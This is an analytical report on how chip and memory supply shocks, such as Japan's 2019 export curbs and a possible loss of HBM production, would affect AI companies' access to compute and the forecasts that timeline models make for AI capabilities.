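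Korean firms bought nearly an extra month's worth of Japanese photoresist in July. Two months later, their purchases had fallen to about a third below normal and stayed there for roughly six months, presumably while they used up the stock. Since the rule didn't cover most photoresist, they were probably also preparing for Japan to extend it. Kim found similar jumps in imports of phosphoric acid, varnishes, scouring pastes and unexposed photographic plates, none of which were among the three restricted materials. In a tight market, hoarding like this could spread a shortage to materials and countries that a government never meant to restrict.

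Samsung also bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian plant part-owned by the Japanese company JSR. Photoresist doesn't keep that long, so the plant probably delivered it in batches. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium in the third quarter of 2019 was more than ten times what it would otherwise have been. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Korea was buying EUV photoresist.

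They call this a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because Japanese photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, and some of the product may have been Japanese photoresist that reached Korea through Belgium. Even photoresist made in Belgium came from a partly Japanese supplier, so Korea might lose this source in a dispute in which Japan also restricted ingredients or technology.

Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports, by contrast, fell. In July and August, imports from Japan were about $10 million below normal, and extra purchases from Taiwan made up only a little over a quarter of the shortfall. Over the 18 months after the announcement, total imports fell by 53%, and even those from China fell by 35%. Kim thinks Korean producers filled much of the gap. Goodman and colleagues note that fabs might also have been using up stock or consuming less in the first two months.

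### How much the rule itself changed

Imports can fall for many reasons, so Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each material to South Korea with its exports of the same material to other countries, and with its exports of related chemicals. This difference-in-differences method removes changes that affected all buyers or all of Korea's trade. They estimate that the rule cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019.

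To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending the rule had applied to some other product or country. The drop in hydrogen fluoride was well outside the usual range of those results. They found no clear effect on the other two materials, but EUV photoresist may still have been affected, because ordinary photoresist in the same customs category could easily hide a change.

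Effects further down the supply chain are harder to measure. Korea exports most of its chips, so exports give a rough idea of how much Samsung and SK hynix produced. The quantity of chips exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was also weak, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive.

They also estimate that Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands were 98.6% lower in the third quarter than they would have been without the curbs. They suggest that chipmakers stopped buying machines because the supply of chemicals to run them was uncertain. That explanation seems doubtful, since a fab uses its machines for many years and Japan granted the first licence within five weeks. The memory slump could also have led chipmakers to postpone deliveries.

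Kim takes a different approach and models how a buyer decides what to do. The risk of losing access to Japan encourages the buyer to stockpile, while the extra paperwork encourages it to switch suppliers. To estimate the perceived risk, Kim uses the number of news articles about the dispute:

chance of refusal = Φ(−1.804 + 0.226 × ln(articles + 1))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first half of August 2019 there were 1,617 articles, which gives a 45% chance of losing access in the next two weeks. With no articles, the chance is about 4%. Kim chose the two constants to make the model fit the import data, so the 45% does not directly measure what buyers believed.

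The model reproduces the July rise in photoresist well, at 202 compared with the actual 192. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that buyers mostly stockpile a material when Japan supplies more than 70% of it and mostly switch when Japan supplies less than half.

The model does worse on hydrogen fluoride. For July to December, it predicts imports at 29% of normal, but they were actually 8%. Kim assumes that Japan always allowed the shipments, so this gap is what we'd expect if officials were holding up liquid hydrogen fluoride. But the model's prediction was still too high over the full 18 months, most of which came after the approvals. The growth of Korean producers, which the model leaves out, probably explains some of the rest.

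### Japan's suppliers and their new competitors

Japan sold Korea $66.9 million of hydrogen fluoride in 2018. An 88% fall would reduce Japanese producers' sales by about $59 million a year, which is tiny for Japan but serious for a specialised chemical company. Shares in Stella Chemifa, one of the producers, fell 16% between 1 July and 7 August 2019.

Makioka and Zhang report that sales at four Japanese suppliers fell by 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021, or about 15% altogether. The same companies' Korean subsidiaries sold 56% more in 2019 to 2021 than in 2016 to 2018, so some of the business moved to Korea but stayed under Japanese ownership. Sales at four Korean competitors rose 39% between the same periods, though they had already been growing before the dispute. Makioka and Zhang treat these figures as only suggestive, since other events could have affected such a small group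 of companies.

The South Korean government helped by raising its support for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that listed Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their factories and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. These companies may already have had most of the knowledge they needed, which would explain why hydrogen fluoride was quicker to replace than a product Korean firms would have had to invent.

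### Why production continued

Rearranging the survival rule for gases shows how much stock a fab needs to get through a delay:

months of stock needed = share of supply restricted × months without deliveries

The table applies this to the 2019 delays and to two worse cases, on the assumptions that the rule covers every grade of the material and that deliveries return to normal with the first approval. Kim's import shares are used as a proxy for a fab's dependence on Japan, except in the fourth row.

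| Case | Share restricted | Time without deliveries | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist, first licence after five weeks | 94% | 1.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Photoresist, if licences had taken three months | 94% | 3 months | 2.8 months |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride, average buyer | 43% | 4.4 months | 1.9 months |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride, buyer that used only Japanese supply | 100% | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
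| Photoresist, one-year embargo | 94% | 12 months | 11.3 months |

Japan's export licences seem to explain most of the outcome for photoresist. A fab that started with about a month of stock could have waited for a licence, and the rule did not cover ordinary photoresist. Supply from Belgium provided extra protection for EUV photoresist.

Fabs received no new Japanese liquid hydrogen fluoride until November, so licences can't explain how they kept running before then. Samsung reportedly asked its suppliers to hold three months of chemicals. That would have been enough for the average buyer, but a production line that used only Japanese supply would have needed another source by early October.

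Some of that supply came from Taiwan and from existing Korean producers such as Foosung, which by mid-July had reportedly received requests to make more. Samsung later started using hydrogen fluoride from the Korean firms Soulbrain and RAM Technology in part of its production. But the government didn't announce Soulbrain's technology for mass-producing the high-purity liquid until January 2020, so the technology may have come too late to help much in autumn 2019.

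The memory slump made the curbs easier to cope with. In 2019, the three largest memory makers each reported sales more than 30% lower than in 2018. Falling prices caused much of that drop, but a fab that also slowed production would have used less of each chemical. Weak demand also makes a small loss of output harder to detect, because customers can wait or buy from another supplier.

Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in Korean chip companies' profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. This is weak evidence that the curbs did no harm, because their comparison also did not detect the slump. They also cite a September 2019 survey in which 60% of Korean chipmakers expected production problems at their subcontractors. The survey shows that the industry took the threat seriously, but not that the problems happened.

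### An embargo during a shortage

A fab that lost 94% of its photoresist supply for a year would need more than 11 months of stock to keep running normally. Photoresist keeps for six months at most, so no fab could prepare for such an embargo by stockpiling alone. With three months of stock, the fab could run normally for 3.2 months. It would need several more months to qualify a replacement, if it could find one.

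There might be no alternative suppliers of EUV photoresist. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most firms outside Asia had stopped developing it and would need several years to start again. Korean memory makers barely used EUV then, so the photoresist controls mainly threatened Samsung's logic chips. Newer DRAM needs EUV for several layers, so the same controls today would put much more of the HBM supply at risk.

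A lack of photoresist would also affect HBM deliveries sooner than a halt in new wafer starts would, because the fab couldn't finish any wafer that still had a layer to print.

Samsung and SK hynix could save their photoresist for HBM. If HBM used a fifth of their DRAM wafers and the same kinds of photoresist as other DRAM, three months of stock would be enough for 15 months of HBM production, but the photoresist would spoil within six months. Meanwhile, the rest of the DRAM market would lose most of its Korean supply, including the ordinary memory that AI servers need.

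We can't infer from the 2019 case how long fabs would take to recover from a photoresist embargo, because they never lost their supply. The case does suggest that a short licensing delay shouldn't reduce accelerator output if stocks are adequate. The length of the delay therefore matters more for a timeline model than whether a government calls its policy a licence rule or a ban.

Japan kept its controls on hydrogen fluoride for more than three years, even though its producers lost most of their Korean sales and hadn't recovered them by the end of 2020. Such losses give Japan a commercial reason to avoid long export curbs, but forecasters shouldn't assume that they would quickly end a political dispute.

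## Who goes short when chips are scarce

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage partly by outbidding other users, and AI companies might get through a chip shortage the same way. If so, forecasters could ignore many partial shocks, because AI companies would still get the chips for frontier training runs (those that train the most capable models of their time). This argument relies on price rationing, in which the price of a scarce good rises until the buyers who value it least give it up.

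### A market with 80 chips instead of 100

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six groups of users want 100 accelerators between them and that every chip goes to the highest bidder.

| Use | Chips wanted | Most the user would pay per chip | Bought at output of 100 | Bought at output of 80 | Bought at output of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs at frontier laboratories | 5 | $90,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
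| Experiments at frontier laboratories | 20 | $70,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Serving those laboratories' customers | 25 | $60,000 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Other large AI services | 25 | $45,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Start-ups | 15 | $35,000 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Universities | 10 | $25,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When output falls by 20%, the price rises from $25,000 to $35,000. Universities lose all ten of their chips and start-ups lose ten of their 15, but the frontier laboratories lose none. They want half the chips, so they start to lose some only when output falls by more than half:

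laboratories' loss = 1 − (remaining output ÷ laboratories' share of demand), or zero if that is negative

At an output of 40, the loss is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%, all of it from serving customers.

The laboratories' 50 chips cost $1.25 million before the shock and $1.75 million after it. A laboratory that couldn't raise its budget would buy 29% fewer chips at the new price. The table also makes three assumptions that real markets only partly meet: that every chip is for sale at once, that a chip one group gives up suits another, and that a laboratory would cut anything else before a final training run.

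### Phones and PCs lose their memory

Ordinary DRAM provides the best evidence that AI can outbid other buyers. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) described a surge in DRAM prices in late 2025 as AI data centres tried to buy more than the makers could supply. Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* reported that contract prices for PC memory were on course to rise by a record 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* gives further DRAM price increases of about 80%, 40% and 20% in the next three quarters respectively. Other estimates are lower for some quarters, but all show a steep rise.

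Device makers responded by raising prices and selling less. The table shows IDC's December forecast. Most of the figures come from Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), but the PC total and average phone price for 2025 are calculated from the later figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | About 180 million |
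| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

These forecasts have changed a lot over time and differ between firms. In February, Gartner (2026) expected phone shipments to fall by 8.4% in 2026. By August, IDC expected a fall of 16.7%, which it has since reduced to 14%. For 2027, Counterpoint Research expects a fall of 6%, about half IDC's figure, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). But the decline is well established. Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

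Cheap phones suffered most, as price rationing would predict. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), which expected iPhone shipments to fall by just 1.3% over the year. Patel estimates that the DRAM in an iPhone went from about $50 to $150, which Apple can add to the price of a $1,000 phone much more easily than a maker of $100 phones can. (The people who lose out are those who can pay least. They may need a phone more than the people who keep buying them.)

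Memory makers have moved capacity towards AI. They shipped fewer bits of phone memory in the third quarter, and *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that they are still moving advanced production to server memory and may supply less PC memory in 2027. It is unclear how much capacity they have left to move. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, but Patel said in March that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of demand.

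Even a large fall in device sales would free only a small share of the memory that accelerators need. IDC's forecast implies about 314 million fewer phones and 69 million fewer PCs in 2027 than in 2025. If each missing phone would have had 4 GB of DRAM and each PC 16 GB, which are guesses, that frees about 2.4 billion GB. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would make about 790 million GB of HBM, enough for 2.7 million B300s. That is about a tenth of the 26 million high-end accelerators DIGITIMES expects in 2027, and memory makers would still need the equipment to stack the DRAM.

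Patel expected a much bigger shift, projecting 800 million phones in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, far below IDC's figures. Buyers have given up less memory than he predicted, partly because many accepted higher prices.

Winning these bids can also leave AI companies with less to spend on everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, including $102 on memory, and spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Patel put memory's share for 2026 at only about 30%, so these percentages are uncertain. But if TrendForce is even roughly right, higher memory prices could take up most of the growth in cloud companies' budgets.

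### Leading-edge logic

Logic wafers have also moved to AI, though fewer figures are public. Dylan Patel says Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia will use more than 70% of that capacity in 2027. Part of this shift is ordinary turnover, since Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm. But Dylan Patel says that TSMC earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips, and that Apple is talking to other manufacturers because it is being squeezed.

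The four main accelerator designers used only about a tenth of leading-edge logic in 2025, so a 20% loss of these wafers needn't have reduced accelerator output. The collapse in cheap phones frees few of these wafers, because cheap phones mostly use chips made on older processes. The wafers needed for AI would have to come from expensive phones, PCs and server processors, whose buyers are harder to outbid.

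### HBM and packaging have few other users

In an HBM shortage, AI designers would mostly bid against each other. The four designers took 97% of HBM in late 2025, so if supply fell by 20%, they would be 17.5% short even if they took every stack from everyone else (1 − 0.8/0.97). They used about 85% of CoWoS, so the same cut there would leave them about 6% short if they took all the remaining capacity and the other customers' packaging lines suited their chips.

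Prices reflect this difference. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reports that in January 2026 analysts expected the price of ordinary DRAM to rise by 54% to 116% over the year, depending on the maker, but that of HBM by only 1% to 22%. HBM was already expensive, and most of it was under contract. A sudden loss of HBM would probably raise its price sharply, but the higher price wouldn't free up more stacks, because there are no other users to divert them from.

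Designers might instead spread the memory over more chips. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering 8-layer HBM stacks instead of 12-layer ones for Rubin Ultra. Each chip would have a third less memory, and the same supply of DRAM dies could support 50% more chips. The memory would cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, because each stack still needs a base die.

A large HBM shock would therefore reduce accelerator output, and price rationing could protect frontier laboratories only at the expense of other AI users.

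### How much compute the other AI users have

A lot of AI computing still takes place outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
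| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide, which would give the laboratories 38%. The estimate assumes that chips take three months to install. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the laboratories used about half.

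A supply shock removes new chips, so the laboratories' share of new capacity matters more than their share of total capacity. If all five quadrupled their compute in 2025, as OpenAI did, while the world total tripled to 16 million, they took about 43% of the new capacity. By the earlier formula, accelerator output could fall by 57% before they had to go short.

That limit is too high, because some of the other users are rich too. Meta and Google use their chips to run recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements and earn much of the companies' revenue. If a quarter of new capacity went to uses like these and stayed there, the limit would fall to 32%.

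AI laboratories can displace other users in the rental market. Patel calculates that running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and says laboratories have signed two- and three-year deals at up to $2.40 an hour as other customers' contracts expired. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI is itself a frontier laboratory, so a particular laboratory may not keep its chips even if frontier training as a whole does.

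This reserve is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At 80%, any loss of more than 20% of output would cut into their supply, however much they could pay.

### What a laboratory would cut

Frontier laboratories use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much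 smaller Chinese companies.

OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, meaning the running of finished models, mostly for customers. By 2025, inference took about half of its compute. If final runs were still about 10% of the R&D half, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided roughly like this:

| Use | Share | Share if other R&D absorbs a 20% loss | Share if serving absorbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
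| Final training runs | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Experiments and other R&D | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| Serving customers | 50% | 50% | 30% |

If OpenAI lost a fifth of its compute, it could therefore preserve its final training runs by cutting compute for other research by 44%, for serving users by 40%, or for both by about 21%.

The 5% is an average over a year and probably understates how much a final run needs at its peak. A run that used 5% of a year's compute in three months would occupy a fifth of the chips for that time, and they would have to be in data centres with fast links between them. The 5% is also a share of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research sit idle more often, so final runs make up a larger share of the calculations performed. Nobody outside the company knows whether the 2024 ratio still held in 2025, let alone in late 2026.

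Cutting the service would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference compute. If revenue fell in proportion to that compute, OpenAI would lose $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of inference compute it gave up, and some of that revenue pays for the next model. Patel similarly calculates that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts of compute for inference alone to earn another $60 billion a year. He expected Anthropic to run so short of compute that it would have to turn away some demand, for instance by raising prices.

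Not all customers bring in the same revenue, though. A laboratory could give free users a smaller model or lower limits before it turned away paying companies. This would be price rationing inside the laboratory, and for a few months it might free a good deal of compute with little loss of revenue. In a longer shortage, rivals with more compute could take the laboratory's customers.

Cutting experiments would protect the current model but set back later ones, because laboratories use experiments to find better algorithms and to test what will work at scale. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and thinks compute may matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. If a laboratory stopped most of its experiments to protect its final training run, it would therefore protect only a small part of what a timeline model should measure.

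OpenAI hasn't had to make this choice on a large scale. Its total compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so R&D compute roughly tripled even as inference rose from about a quarter of its compute spending to half of its compute. The recent split is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its total compute stopped growing.

### Contracts and prepayments

Unlike the invented market, TSMC doesn't sell every chip to the highest bidder. Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices and was giving capacity to customers who committed early. Nvidia had offered non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did, and had about $90 billion of long-term contracts.

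Google had plenty of money and its own frontier laboratory but, by Patel's account, asked too late to get all the TPU capacity it wanted. In the third quarter of 2025, it asked TSMC for more capacity several times in six weeks, largely so that it could sell chips to Anthropic. Demand for its own Gemini models then rose quickly and it asked again, but TSMC said it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5% to 10% for 2026. Patel says he pieced this story together from supply-chain data, so some details may be wrong.

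Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices. Designers could easily afford that, so TSMC would still have to choose which of them to supply.

Memory makers have raised prices far more, but contracts limit how much of their output is open to bidding. Price caps in long-term agreements covered nearly half of DRAM purchases in late 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. If suppliers honour all their contracts after a shock, everyone else absorbs the loss:

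loss for buyers without contracts = fall in supply ÷ share of supply not under contract

If half of supply is under contract and those orders are filled first, a 20% fall in output would cut other buyers' supply by 40%. If 80% is under contract, the same fall would leave them with nothing. This favours the laboratories whose chip suppliers and cloud companies committed early, however much other laboratories would pay now.

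However, a supplier might not honour every contract. Many supply agreements excuse the seller after a fire or a war, and the seller may then cut deliveries to all customers by the same percentage to avoid favouring one. Equal cuts would hurt fast-growing laboratories more than price rationing would. A university that bought no new chips would lose nothing, but a laboratory that planned to quadruple its compute in a year would depend on new chips for three-quarters of its year-end compute. If it received 20% fewer of them, it would end the year 15% below plan.

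Buyers can partly undo a bad allocation by reselling. Computing time is easy to resell, as Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI shows, but it is hard to resell an HBM stack that one designer has qualified for its own chip, or a wafer of one company's dies. Price rationing should therefore work best once the chips are in data centres, though even there little capacity is for sale at any one time. More than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts of over three years, according to Patel, and most of OpenAI's is on five-year deals.

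### Small laboratories, universities and governments

Buyers with short contracts and fixed budgets run short first. If GPU rental prices rise by 30%, a university group with a fixed grant can afford 23% less computing. Smaller AI companies are in a similar position. MiniMax reported $141 million of R&D compute spending over a year and Z.ai $216 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

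A long shortage that stopped outside research could later slow progress at frontier laboratories too, because they use published methods and hire people who learned to train models elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it would probably take too long to matter in a shock of a few months.

Governments could also allocate memory themselves instead of leaving it to the market. In June 2026, American trade groups for carmakers, medical device makers, telecoms companies and others asked the Trump administration to address the memory shortage, according to CSIS. OpenAI alone had reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. A government that reserved memory for hospitals or car factories would leave less for AI companies to buy. It might instead put its own country's AI labs first, as American export controls did with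 HBM.

So far, AI has kept its priority. IDC expects even the new memory capacity due in 2028 to go to AI and servers first, because memory makers earn higher margins on them. A sudden shock that left carmakers or hospitals without chips might change that, since the losses would be easier to see than a gradual rise in phone prices.

### How large a shock frontier laboratories could avoid

The table combines the shares above. It assumes that the lost input is the binding constraint for accelerators, that the four designers can take all of it from non-AI users, and that frontier laboratories can then outbid everyone else for the finished chips. The 43% column uses the five laboratories' estimated share of new capacity in 2025, and the 80% column shows a future in which they dominate the market.

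| Supply lost | Accelerator output lost | Laboratories' loss at 43% share | Laboratories' loss at 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of leading-edge logic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% of CoWoS | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% of HBM | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of CoWoS | 41% | 0% | 26% |
| 50% of HBM | 48% | 0% | 36% |
| 82% of HBM (all Korean production) | 81% | 57% | 77% |

These are the smallest losses the laboratories could expect. If suppliers cut every accelerator buyer equally, the laboratories would lose the same percentage of new chips as everyone else, shown in the second column. Their actual losses would probably fall between these two levels, and closer to equal cuts in the first months, while contracts and chips already in production limit how many chips can move between buyers.

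AI looks well protected against a shortage of leading-edge logic, because a 20% loss could fall almost entirely on phones and PCs. That protection will weaken as AI uses more 3 nm wafers. For HBM and CoWoS, the laboratories could avoid a 20% loss only by taking chips from other AI users. At their 2025 share they could probably avoid much of it, but by the end of the decade there may be few other AI users left to take chips from. A loss of Korean HBM would be too large for any laboratory to avoid by paying more.

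In all these cases, a laboratory could still finish a training run that used 5% of its compute. Starting a run several times larger would be harder, because it would require new chips and the laboratory would have fewer chips left for the experiments that make a larger run worthwhile. A timeline model that treats frontier training as protected should do so only for runs of about the present size, and should separately reduce the compute available for research.

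## How lost chips delay AI capabilities in timeline models

A chip shortage delays AI by less time than the shortage lasts, because installed chips keep running and later production soon far exceeds the loss. How soon depends on how fast computing capacity is growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

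### From lost output to months of delay

Suppose output grows at a constant rate and no chips retire. Growth of 2.5 times a year means that output is proportional to e^(gt), where t is time in years and g = ln 2.5 = 0.916. Adding up all past output gives installed compute:

installed compute at time t = e^(gt) ÷ g

Now suppose a shock removes a fraction x of output for D years and ends at time zero. The lost chips add up to x(1 − e^(−gD)) ÷ g. Without the shock, installed compute would have been 1 ÷ g, so the shortfall, as a share of the expected total, is:

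s = x(1 − e^(−gD))

To turn this into time, we can ask how long ago the undisturbed path stood at the reduced level:

delay = −ln(1 − s) ÷ g

If installed compute is expected to grow 2.5-fold a year and accelerator makers lose 30% of their output for six months, installed compute ends that period 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.458)), or 11%, below the expected total. That puts it about 1.5 months behind schedule. If output then returns to its old path, the lost chips are not replaced, but the expected total grows 2.5-fold over the next year, so the shortfall shrinks to 4.4% and the delay to about 0.6 months.

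The table applies the formulas to disruptions from earlier sections. It assumes that the failed input limits output, that nobody has stockpiles, and that output returns to its previous path afterwards.

| Case | Output lost | Duration | Shortfall at the end | Delay at the end | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a TSMC packaging plant | 22% | 6 months | 8% | 1.1 months | 0.4 months |
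| Fire closes a large HBM site | 25% | 6 months | 9% | 1.3 months | 0.5 months |
| War stops Korean HBM production | 82% | 1 year | 49% | 8.9 months | 2.9 months |
| All accelerator production stops | 100% | 1 year | 60% | 12 months | 3.6 months |

The last column is far too optimistic for the war and the complete stop, because destroyed factories wouldn't immediately return to their old growth path.

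The delay at the end of a shock is at most x × D, the months of normal output lost. In the first example, this limit is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months, while the exact delay is 1.5 months.

The growth rate barely affects the delay at the end of the shock, but slower growth makes the delay last longer. An older Epoch AI estimate has total installed capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. At that rate, the 30% loss would cause a delay of about 1.5 months, falling to 0.4 months a year later. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would start at 1.7 months and fall to 1.1 months a year later.

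Ignoring retirements matters even less. At 2.5-fold growth, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of the total.

The unit used to count chips could matter more. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates H100-equivalents from how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, which ignores memory. Epoch AI also found that in one year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If designers responded to an HBM shortage by putting less memory on each chip, the H100-equivalent count could look normal while laboratories had less capacity to run agents.

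### When growth slows

These delays all shrink because output returns to its old path. But if Korea, for example, permanently withheld a tenth of its HBM, accelerator output would stay about 8% below its old path, and the delay would rise to about 1.1 months and stay there. If output growth slowed, the delay would keep increasing. The table compares these three cases. The third assumes that g is halved, so output grows 1.58-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

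| Time since the start | 30% lost for six months | 8% lost permanently | Growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 1 year | 0.9 months | 0.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 2 years | 0.4 months | 0.9 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 years | 0.1 months | 1.0 months | 10.7 months |

For the first six months, halved growth looks less harmful than the temporary shock, but after the first few years it adds about six months of delay for every year it lasts.

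A long halt in deliveries of EUV machines could slow growth in this way, though AI companies might put off the effect for a year or so by taking capacity from phones and PCs. If a halt held output flat for a year, as in the first section's example, installed compute would end the year 23% below its expected level, a delay of about 3.5 months. (The first section's figure was 28% because it counted in whole quarters, which starts from a slightly lower output.) If output then resumed its 2.5-fold growth, the delay would keep rising, to about eight months a year later and eventually to nearly 12, because every later batch of chips would arrive a year late. A forecaster who stopped counting when deliveries resumed would miss most of the delay.

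Compute growth at frontier laboratories may slow even without a shock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a 2025 scenario about AI progress, projected that world compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the company's own compute would grow about 3.4-fold. That rate can't continue once the company has most of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would then need a faster overall buildout, which would require dramatic economic changes because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

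If the leading company's growth fell from 3.4-fold to 2.25-fold, it would eventually lose about four months each year. A supply shock after that slowdown would also last longer, because growth would be slower and the company would have fewer other users to outbid.

### From compute to the length of tasks

Timeline models must also link compute to what AI can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a link for the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

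They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train a model. A measures how effectively algorithms use that compute, so A × C is "effective compute". E is the compute used for experiments. The exponents λ and β are both positive. λ sets how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas get to find as algorithms improve.

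The first equation implies that the horizon's growth depends on the growth of training compute plus the growth of A. If experiment compute grows steadily for long enough, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Assuming that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, the result is:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

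This argument depends heavily on assuming that experiment compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. The fact that two trends rise together doesn't show that one causes the other. The paper's appendix adds human researchers as a second input and finds that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. The result changes little because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

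### Testing the link on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

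A single slope for every combination of family and benchmark explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, probably in part because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same data, which uses compute less efficiently as models grow. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

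The test isn't decisive, according to the paper, because it covers only two families and the corrected data still curve slightly. It also covers only half of the argument: it shows that more training compute lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't show whether experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve. The role of experiment compute matters a lot for a supply shock because, by the paper's estimate, algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a wide margin of error.

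### Why one-month tasks moved from 2029 to 2033

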